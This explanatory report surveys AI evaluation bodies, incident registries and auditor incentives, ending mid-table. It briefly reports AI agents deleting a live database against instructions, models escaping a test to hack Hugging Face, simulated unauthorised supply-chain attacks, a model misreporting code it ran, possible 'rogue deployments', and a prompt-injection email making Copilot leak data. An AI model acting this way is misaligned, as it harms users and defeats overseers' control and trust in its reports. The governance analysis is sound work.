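# Independent AI evaluation bodies and shared incident registries as means of accountability

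## What evaluation bodies and incident registries are, and what accountability requires

Independent evaluation bodies are outside organisations that test artificial intelligence (AI) systems and check the safety claims of the companies that make them. Incident registries keep records of events in which an AI system did harm or, in some registries, nearly did. Governments run some of these institutions, and non-profit groups and private firms run many of the others. Both give outsiders a way to learn how an AI system behaves without relying wholly on its developer, the company or group that trained it.

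Evaluation bodies do much of their work before a model is released. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested unreleased models from leading developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these tests uncovered safety problems, which the developers fixed before launch.

An incident registry is built from reports of individual events. If a developer loses control of one of its most capable models and someone is injured as a result, California law gives the developer 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Such reports form a registry once officials keep them together and can compare them.

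### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues distinguish between evaluation, verification and audit, which overlap. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it. Verification checks whether one specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims. This provides assurance, which is a degree of confidence that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a given standard. A team that measures how well a model finds security flaws in software has carried out an evaluation. For an audit, the team would also need a standard for what level of this skill is acceptable, and evidence about the safeguards around the model.

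Evaluators also differ in how close they are to the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes a spectrum from in-house staff through contractors to fully independent outsiders. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, defines third-party evaluation more broadly, as evaluation by any organisation distinct from the developer. A firm that the developer chooses and pays still qualifies, so readers can't tell from the words "third-party" on a test report how independent the evaluator was.

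### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The most widely shared definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member states. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads directly or indirectly to any of these harms:

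- injury or other harm to people's health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Hazards include near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Experts and government delegates took more than 18 months to agree on this wording, according to the OECD's own summary, *Name it to tame it*.

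Two events from 2025 illustrate the OECD's distinction between an incident and a hazard. In July, a coding agent (an AI system that acts through software tools) on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database, although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. In June, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on the message. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records the Replit case as realised harm. It records the Copilot case as a demonstration, because Kumar, HN and colleagues found no documented harm to a customer. In OECD terms, the Replit case is an incident and the Copilot case is a hazard.

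The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit group, accepts any alleged "harm or near harm event" as an incident, as McGregor, Paeth and Lam explained in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022). The OECD classes near misses as hazards instead, so the two sources' incident counts are not comparable. The database's editors do not count a vulnerability as an incident if nobody has yet exploited it. When researchers showed that small changes to a street sign could fool image-recognition software, for example, the editors filed the finding as an "issue".

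A law's wording determines what a company must disclose. California's AI safety law ties loss of control to death or bodily injury. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law did not cover the break-in, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

### Accountability as a relation

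Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must give the forum information about its conduct, and must explain and justify that conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. This definition is stricter than everyday usage, in which "accountability" often means little more than good conduct, so it can be used to check whether an arrangement qualifies. For an AI developer, the information might be a set of test results, and the explanation might be its reasons for releasing a model despite a worrying result. A regulator might judge those reasons inadequate and impose a fine.

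Transparency alone does not meet this definition, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise what an organisation publishes. OpenAI's disclosure of six reports of odd model behaviour, which CBS News covered in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, gave readers information but did not by itself give them a right to an answer. Bovens also holds that being held to account differs from volunteering information because consequences are possible, even if nobody imposes them. These can include bad publicity or a veto over the actor's decisions, as well as legal penalties.

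Bovens was writing about public authorities in the European Union, which owe citizens an account because their power comes from citizens. A private developer has such a duty only if a law, a contract or its own promise creates one, and the developer can withdraw its promise.

An evaluation body can supply information that does not rely on the developer's word, but how much it can supply depends on its access. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary user. Evaluators can obtain explanations if the developer's staff have to answer their questions, and they can pass judgement if there is a standard to apply. They usually cannot impose consequences. Bovens describes the same limit in public audit offices, which expose waste and recommend changes but leave enforcement to parliament. He calls this "diagonal"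 accountability, in which the auditor has little power over the organisation but reports to somebody who does. An AI evaluator likewise needs to report to a regulator, court, insurer or large customer with power over the developer.

A registry supplies less on its own, because its editors can use press reports and public disclosures to record an event without the developer's cooperation, but they cannot make anyone explain it. In 390 of the 487 records that Kumar and colleagues collected, the public sources did not show how the system's safeguards had performed. An entry in their registry shows only that a source made the claim. Investigators or courts have to make the judgement, and they may first have to work out whose conduct to judge. Bovens calls this "the problem of many hands". It is acute in AI, where, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, the signs of one incident can be scattered among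 the developer, its cloud provider and the companies that built products on the model.

The four parts can also work against one another. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) that companies understand their own failures best but have strong reasons not to write them down, since a plaintiff's lawyer may obtain the document. He wants AI to adopt aviation's blameless reporting culture, which treats a first failure as a chance to learn. Bovens also values learning, but thinks the threat of sanctions helps drive it. Aviation suggests that blameless reporting and sanctions can coexist. Its safety system, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, includes protection for people who report problems, mandatory incident reporting and, in some cases, criminal liability.

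### What tests miss and what incident records add

Evaluators look for failures before they happen, but they can test only for those that somebody has thought of. Sidhu and colleagues write that a system may pass its tests and fail later because it behaves in ways nobody foresaw, attackers compromise it, or people use it in ways the testers had not considered. Evaluators can learn from records of real failures what else to test for.

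Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for AI agents. Each case combines one of 17 software tools with one of 62 attacks, in which an attacker hides an instruction in the material that the tool passes to the agent. The registry holds 92 failures in which no attacker took part, 87 of which did real harm. For instance, agents ran destructive commands or published material that nobody had told them to publish. An agent could resist every attack in InjecAgent and still fail in these ways. To catch such failures, testers would have to vary the agent's workload, its permissions and the state of the system around it, without any hostile input.

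The 92 records cannot be used to estimate how common such failures are. The registry includes only what people chose to disclose, nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble over the same period, and one research website supplied the largest block of records. The researchers also acknowledge that their employer sells security products for agents. The narrower finding still holds, because a few well-documented cases are enough to show that a kind of failure exists and that a given test leaves it out. The omission is not a defect in InjecAgent, which tests only for planted instructions, but it would be a mistake to read a good score on it as evidence that an agent is safe in general.

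Incident records can shape audits too. Brundage and colleagues proposed four categories of risk for auditors to cover, including deliberate misuse and unintended system behaviour, and then checked them against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The only entries outside these categories involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did not cause very significant harm.

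The weakness of incident records is that they come after the damage. The United States made pre-market approval of medicines mandatory only after a 1937 drug disaster killed more than 100 people, and Brundage and colleagues cite this as a precedent to avoid. For harms on that scale, only testing before release can provide a warning before people are hurt. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to return after a serious incident, since the incident can show that an earlier conclusion no longer holds.

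### From aviation to AI law

Both institutions have precedents in older industries. In aviation, investigators systematically study accidents and near misses. In finance, outside auditors review confidential records and publish a conclusion that investors rely on, although the collapses of Enron and Wirecard showed how badly this can fail when auditors depend on a few large clients. Computer security has penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and CVE, a shared catalogue of known software flaws. McGregor had aviation and nuclear power in mind when he began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. The database opened to the public about two years later and held slightly more than 400 incidents by December 2022.

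Governments joined in 2023, at first on voluntary terms. The declaration from that year's AI summit at Bletchley Park in England named evaluations as a key component of AI governance. Hurel and colleagues report that over the next two years the UK institute assessed 30 models, while its US counterpart reached voluntary testing agreements with developers. In 2024 the European Union passed its AI Act, which includes duties to evaluate and to report serious incidents. California followed in 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. In November 2026 the Governor of California announced next steps towards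 mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### The dispute over innovation

Critics and supporters of these institutions disagree most about their drawbacks. Auditing takes money and time, and Brundage and colleagues concede that no gain in efficiency will eliminate this burden. If only some developers take part, the careful ones carry a burden that their rivals avoid. Bovens worries that overly rigorous control in public bodies may squeeze out creativity and leave managers obsessed with rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn that governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait.

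The opposing argument is that credible checks speed up innovation, because hospitals, banks and insurers will adopt a technology sooner if someone they trust has examined it. Brundage and colleagues point to the US Air Commerce Act of 1926, which aviation industry leaders championed because they thought aircraft could not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. The analogy is suggestive, but it comes from advocates of auditing, who could not have measured the effect on adoption because, they say, full audits of the kind they propose did not yet exist in AI when they wrote.

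OpenAI opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face break-in (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). This is evidence that a leading developer now thinks it can operate under stricter rules. It is weaker evidence that compliance is cheap, since a company of OpenAI's size can absorb costs that might stop a smaller rival.

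## The organisations that evaluate AI systems

Non-profit groups, government institutes and commercial firms do most of the outside evaluation of AI systems in late 2026. They differ in who funds them and how much they publish, but nearly all need the developer's consent to see anything an ordinary customer cannot. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office. Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, describes it as the first regulator with binding enforcement authority over frontier AI, a power that took effect on 2 August 2026.

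### Research groups

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Its money comes from foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute, plus a small contract to advise the EU AI Office. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, although several let it use their models free of charge. Its website lists 25 technical staff. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments, according to METR's *Updates*.

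METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in the first half of 2026, is the best argument for this kind of group because it reached a finding that nobody could have reached by testing only the products on sale. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR's researchers access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researchers concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

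However, METR depends on invitations. Between January and early November 2026, its list of updates shows eight assessments that each cover one developer's models or safety practices, six concerning Anthropic and two OpenAI. A developer that never invites METR gets far less scrutiny from it, whether or not its models are safer. An older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explains that the group had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. METR's recent reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to an audit, because the reviewers check the developer's reasoning, but METR cannot make Anthropic act on the reviews.

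Apollo Research specialises in evaluating AI systems for scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. It began as a non-profit project and in January 2026 became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The main reason Apollo Research (2026) gave for the change was that its leaders expected demand for evaluations to outgrow what a non-profit could serve. Investors funded a separate product arm, whose first tools monitor AI coding agents, while philanthropy still supports some of the research.

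The new form may let Apollo grow faster than donations would allow, but it also creates a conflict of interest. The product arm is first seeking customers among companies that build or use the most advanced agents, so Apollo could sell tools to a developer whose models it evaluates. As a safeguard, the company reserves one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. It will reserve a second seat if the board grows to six. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, holds the existing reserved seat, but the other two directors could overrule him in a simple majority vote.

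Redwood Research and Transluce are non-profits that mostly develop methods. Redwood studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, and in 2026 one of its employees worked with someone from METR to test OpenAI's internal monitoring. Transluce builds open-source tools for examining how models behave. In 2025 its researchers found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often described running code that it had not run. Other evaluators can reuse these methods, but neither group regularly evaluates new models.

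### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It calls itself "a startup in government" and has recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also reports having substantial computing resources and priority access to leading models. A state body has an advantage in testing for dangers that involve secret knowledge, such as weapons design. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, accepts that outside testers may be particularly helpful in classified areas, where a developer may lack the data or expertise. The institute's weaknesses are that ministers set its budget and priorities and that it has no legal power to make developers provide a model.

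The Commerce Department created the US counterpart as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

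These agreements give the centre access to most of the leading American models, but its position is weak. No statute sets out its duties, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* expresses doubt that more money alone would give it authority. In November 2026 an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), described a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to the version carried by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026), officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre still works with outside firms. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*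 (2026).

### The US testing framework of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Trump had called off an earlier signing in May because he feared the policy would cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

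A group led by the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, runs the review, and the NSA's director decides which models qualify. A participating developer gives the government access to a model with advanced cybersecurity capabilities for up to 30 days before release. Officials assess the model against classified standards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The government also decides which "trusted partners" may use such models early. De Mooy (2026) noted in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that about 100 organisations had this access by August, but that officials had published no criteria for choosing them.

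The White House completed the framework in August and chose not to publish it. Only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In June, officials had told the Commerce Department's centre to pause public reports on its own model reviews while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

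De Mooy objects that a developer cannot tell in advance whether its model will face review, and cannot challenge a finding whose reasons it has not seen. She does not object to reviewing models before release, or to classifying some technical detail. She points to export controls, under which the US government has long published thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its assessment methods secret. Companies could tell whether the rules applied to them without learning how officials ran the tests.

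There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass published questions and an adversary could learn which weaknesses worry the NSA. These reasons do not apply to the number of models reviewed or the length and outcome of each review, which De Mooy wants the government to publish every year.

Critics also doubt that the review is fully voluntary. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is fighting, such as Anthropic. According to De Mooy, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days that summer. A developer would have good reason to consider this when deciding whether to join the review. The White House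 insists that it is not overseeing all new models, because doing so would harm free speech and innovation.

British practice is much more open, although it too rests on consent. The UK government has published its memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are not legally binding. In December 2025 the institute published its Frontier AI Trends Report, which covers cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). This is a wider range than that of the American review, which focused on cybersecurity. The report gave aggregated results, as techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes, so it is poorly suited to holding any one developer to account.

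In September 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target through software it relies on. The institute has also published an incident report about an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during the institute's cybersecurity testing.

The secret American review may still hold developers to account in Bovens's sense, because the government can question them and has power over them. But Congress, customers and the public have few ways to judge whether the reviewers do their job well or treat companies fairly.

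### Commercial firms, AVERI and the developers' association

Schellman and A-LIGN are private American firms that built their businesses on checking companies' information security. They now also certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Any company can hire them, and they have the staff and routines to serve many clients, including businesses that use AI without developing it. For this certification, they mainly check whether a company has suitable policies and follows them, so a developer could meet the standard and still release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had tested for.

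AIUC, the AI Underwriting Company, is an insurer that also writes standards for AI. It has leverage that the other private bodies lack, because an insurer can charge more or refuse cover when a company fails a check. This leverage works only on companies that want insurance, and the insurer has reason to focus on losses it would have to pay for, which may exclude harm to the wider public.

Demand for commercial auditors is about to rise. In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit.

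The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a US non-profit think tank that promotes auditing and helps to write standards for it. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, co-founded the institute, which launched in January 2026. It plans a few pilot audits but does not want to become a regular auditor. At its launch it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed to employ 14 people for two years, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026).

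Because AVERI does not sell audits, it can criticise weak ones without losing clients. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls the evaluation standard AEF-1 an early "bronze standard", even though his own staff helped to write it. He also reports that no single donor supplies most of AVERI's money. Still, its funders include AIUC, which stands to gain if auditing spreads, and some employees of frontier developers.

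The Frontier Model Forum represents the developers and publishes reports on their safety practices. Its members and philanthropists set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research, including new evaluations, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum can spread good practice among competitors who would otherwise share little, but it cannot act as a check on the companies that support it. Its guidance leaves developers to decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders.

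| Body | Legal form | Funding | Staff, where known | Who can commission its work | What it publishes | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | US non-profit | Donations; small EU contract; free use of developers' models | 25 technical staff listed | Developers and public bodies, by agreement | Model evaluations, reviews of developers' risk reports, incident investigations | None |
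| Apollo Research | US public benefit corporation | Investors; some philanthropy | – | Developers; customers for its monitoring tools | Research on scheming; proposals for evaluators | None |
| Redwood Research, Transluce | US non-profits | Mainly donations | – | Mostly set their own research; some joint work with developers | Research papers and tools | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a UK government department | UK government | Over 30 technical staff in an early count | UK government; developers take part by agreement | Trend reports, findings on named models, its own incident report | None |
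| US centre (CAISSI) | Part of the US Commerce Department | US government | "Tiny" | US government; developers take part by agreement | Has stopped publishing its research | None |
| Schellman, A-LIGN | Private firms | Clients' fees | – | Any paying client | Certificates; detailed reports go to the client | None |
| AIUC | Private insurer | Private capital and insurance business | – | Companies seeking cover | Standards for AI | Can refuse cover |
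| AVERI | US non-profit think tank | Donations | 14 in its launch budget | Sets its own research; pilot audits by agreement | Research and proposed audit standards | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Developers' non-profit association | Member companies | – | Its members | Reports on industry practice | None |

### A small pool of evaluators

Few people can do this work at the highest level. An evaluator of biological risks, for example, has to understand both biology and how to draw out a model's full capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum says such experts are scarce and few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. It has an interest in saying so, since a shortage gives developers a reason to keep testing in-house. But Brundage, who wants far more outside scrutiny, also worries that auditors will produce poor audits to meet unrealistic deadlines. He told Kahn that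 teams could combine people from audit firms, cybersecurity companies, safety non-profits and universities, so that no one person needs every skill.

Developers are also the evaluators' main rivals for staff. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, explains that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on fine details of how they trained a model. To judge those arguments, METR needs people who might otherwise work for the developers. According to its *Careers* page, METR offers base salaries competitive with those of top AI companies. A civil service with fixed pay scales will find it harder to match those salaries than a well-funded charity does.

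People move between AI developers and evaluators in both directions. Barnes and Brundage both came from OpenAI, while Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Kahn reports that developers often hire qualified people away with lucrative offers. Former insiders know where to look for problems, but an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to go easy on it. Evaluators who used to work for a developer can also attract suspicion. In April 2026 the Trump administration dropped a plan to put a former Anthropic researcher in charge of the US centre, which still had no permanent head in November.

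Some hiring strengthens one organisation by moving expertise from another, without adding to the number of people who can evaluate a frontier model. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist in mid-2026, now appears on METR's staff list.

Evaluators also need enough security to protect a developer's secrets, which is hard for a small group. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff refer to the most sensitive unreleased models only by codename, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Even so, attackers stole a key to the account it uses to access public models in 2026 and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

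### Risks that fall between the bodies

Most of these organisations examine one model or one company at a time. De Mooy argues that this approach misses dangers that arise when many AI agents work together, passing data and permissions between services. A fault could spread through such a network even if each model had passed its own tests, and nobody would be responsible for checking the network as a whole.

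Evaluators also tend to start work late. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. It wants evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees. Apollo would gain business from this, but METR's findings about internal agents support its point that some serious risks exist before a product goes on sale.

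Evaluators also give little attention to more ordinary harms. METR and Apollo concentrate on loss of control, and the American framework concentrates on cybersecurity. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and breaches of labour rights count as AI incidents under the OECD's definition, but no body with privileged access to frontier models focuses mainly on these harms. They often depend on how an employer, bank or public agency uses a model, so an evaluator would have to study that organisation as well as the developer.

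## Who selects, pays and licenses the evaluators

A developer that hires its own auditor can replace it the next year, and the auditor knows this while writing its report. The auditor may lose the client if it reports a damaging finding, even a correct one, and it faces consequences for a false clean report only if somebody finds out. Most commercial auditors of AI companies work on these terms, as will the auditors that Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire from 2028.

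### When honesty pays

Suppose an honest adverse report costs an auditor future fees worth F. A false clean report keeps those fees, but if it is detected, the auditor loses L, which includes fines, damages and the business of other clients. If the probability of detection is p, the expected loss from a false report is pL. The auditor therefore has a financial incentive to report honestly when pL is greater than F.

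An auditor that charges a developer $500,000 a year and expects four more years of work would lose $2 million in fees if an honest report ended the relationship. If a detected false report would cost the auditor $10 million, the chance of detection must exceed 20% to make false reporting unprofitable. At a 10% chance, a false report would cost the auditor $1 million on average and save it $2 million.

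The model is useful for showing what a regulator can change, but it does not predict how often auditors lie, since many would report honestly even at a loss. Rechecking auditors' work raises p, the threat of losing a licence raises L, and taking the choice of auditor away from the developer lowers F. If F fell to $200,000, a detection rate just above 2% would be enough to make honesty more profitable than lying. If one developer supplied so much of the auditor's income that F reached $10 million, even certain detection would not be enough.

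California and Illinois both forbid auditors to accept fees that depend on the result. This protects the auditor's fee for the current year but does little to protect future fees, because a developer unhappy with the result can still hire a different auditor the next year.

Poor audits are also likely to be detected only rarely in AI. A model can have a dangerous ability for years before anyone uses it to do harm, and few people outside the developer have enough access to repeat an auditor's work. An auditor that wants to please the developer can write a favourable report without saying anything false, by agreeing to leave the riskiest questions out of its scope.

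### The Gujarat trial

The best test of a remedy comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit, and each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for some plants but not others.

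The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and divided 473 plants at random into two groups of similar size. One group kept the old system. For the other group, they made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant had no say over the money.
- Technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. These visits are called back-checks.
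- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The researchers then compared what auditors reported in each group with independent measurements of the same pollutants.

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest drop compared with the usual spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

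Chance decided which plants faced the new rules, so other differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. The trial gives less evidence about which change mattered most. Random assignment and central payment lowered F, back-checks raised p, and the bonus rewarded accuracy directly. Because the researchers introduced the first three together, a government that copied only one of them could not count on the same effect.

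The problem the trial identified carries over to AI more easily than the remedy. A developer that hires its own evaluator is in much the same position as a plant that hires its own auditor, and the trial shows how inaccurate reports can be under that arrangement. But pollution limits are numerical, so a second technician with the right instrument can check whether a plant meets them. AI evaluators have few agreed limits, and two competent teams may get different results from the same model because one is better at drawing out its abilities. A second team could still back-check part of the work by rerunning a random sample of the first team's tests on the same version of the model, with the same access. This would expose invented or careless results, but it would not settle whether the overall judgement of risk was sound.

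Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and plenty of firms able to take a smokestack reading. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and perhaps not many more organisations are able to examine them. With only three or four auditors, each will be assigned to the same developers repeatedly and may want to stay on good terms with them.

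The plants cut their emissions because honest reports went to a regulator that could shut plants down. Better incentives for AI auditors would probably make their reports more truthful wherever they were tried. Whether developers would then change their behavior depends on who reads the reports and what power those readers have.

### What financial auditing changed after Enron

Companies still pay their own financial auditors, but lawmakers have tried to limit the harm this arrangement can cause. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts, and Andersen collapsed soon after. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

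The Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, which removed a large part of F. It gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, so the managers who prepare the accounts no longer choose who checks them. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, and members of the audit team generally must wait a year before taking a senior finance job with the client. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. Levies on those companies and on brokers fund the board.

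Audit quality remained uneven after these reforms. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, so the figure overstates the problem across the profession, and a poorly supported opinion is not necessarily dishonest. Even so, AI audits will probably need regular inspection long after the rules are in place.

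Andersen's collapse also shows the danger of relying on L alone. The firm stood to lose its whole business, but the partners who handled Enron may have thought detection unlikely, or may have cared more about keeping an important account than about a risk that fell mostly on their colleagues. A rule aimed at an audit firm works only if it changes the incentives of the firm's own staff.

### Four ways to pay for AI evaluation

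The simplest answer to this conflict of interest is to refuse payment from AI companies, as METR does. METR has no fees to lose, and donors could pay for the model use it now accepts for free. But it would still need developers to invite it to evaluate their models, and a developer could stop doing so after a report it disliked.

Market-rate fees, by contrast, can support as many auditors as developers are willing to hire, and they make the companies that create the need for checking pay for it. But the auditor risks losing all of F. Schellman and other commercial firms charge such fees, and California's and Illinois's laws both permit them.

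A publicly funded evaluator depends on ministers instead of the developer. A government eager to attract AI investment, or to stay ahead of a rival country, may not welcome bad news about its leading companies. The US centre's silence in 2026 shows how easily officials can keep such an evaluator's findings from the public.

Pooled funding comes closest to the Gujarat design. Developers pay into a common fund, and somebody else uses it to pay the evaluators. Anthropic proposed this in mid-2026, with government funding as an alternative, in a policy framework that also suggested licensing evaluators. The company wanted evaluators to be free to publish their concerns, including any about the developer's conduct during the review, as long as they kept confidential information secret. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 813* (2026),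 sets out the plan at length.

If developers control the pool and vote on its grants, an evaluator that offends one of them may still suffer for it. The Frontier Model Forum's safety fund supports research and does not assign auditors to companies. Illinois has a better starting point because its new law makes each large developer pay a proportional share of the state's cost of running the scheme. Each developer will still buy its own audits, but the state could extend the levy to cover them without creating a new way to collect money.

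### Regulatory markets

Licensing addresses auditors' competence, which good pay and independence do not guarantee. The most ambitious licensing proposal is "regulatory markets", by Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They published it in 2019 and developed it further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

Under their plan, the government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators devise their own methods for achieving those results and apply to the government for a licence. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The government checks whether the regulators are achieving the results and can withdraw their licences if they are not.

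Competing private regulators may find better methods than a ministry could, and they can pay for scarce experts. But companies still choose and pay their regulator, so a lenient one may win more business. Hadfield and Clark rely on government supervision to prevent this. In terms of the model, they leave F unchanged and count on the risk of losing a licence to make pL large enough. That is plausible for car accidents, which are frequent enough to count, but much less so for a catastrophe that may happen once or never, because a negligent regulator and an excellent one could have the same clean record for years.

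The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for discussion in mid-2026, came close to this design. It would make large frontier developers hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) twice a year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal centre would license the IVOs, receive their findings, and suspend or revoke the licences of those that broke the rules. It could also refer cases to the Attorney General. The centre could therefore compare the work of all the auditors, which no American official can do now.

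### Rules on who may audit

California and Illinois enacted laws on AI auditors in the summer of 2026, and the White House reached a voluntary agreement with six companies soon afterwards. Under all of these measures, the company being audited still chooses and pays its auditor.

| Measure | Must a developer hire an auditor? | Who decides whether an auditor qualifies? | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|
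| California SB 813 | No | A state agency, for auditors that seek designation as IVOs | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
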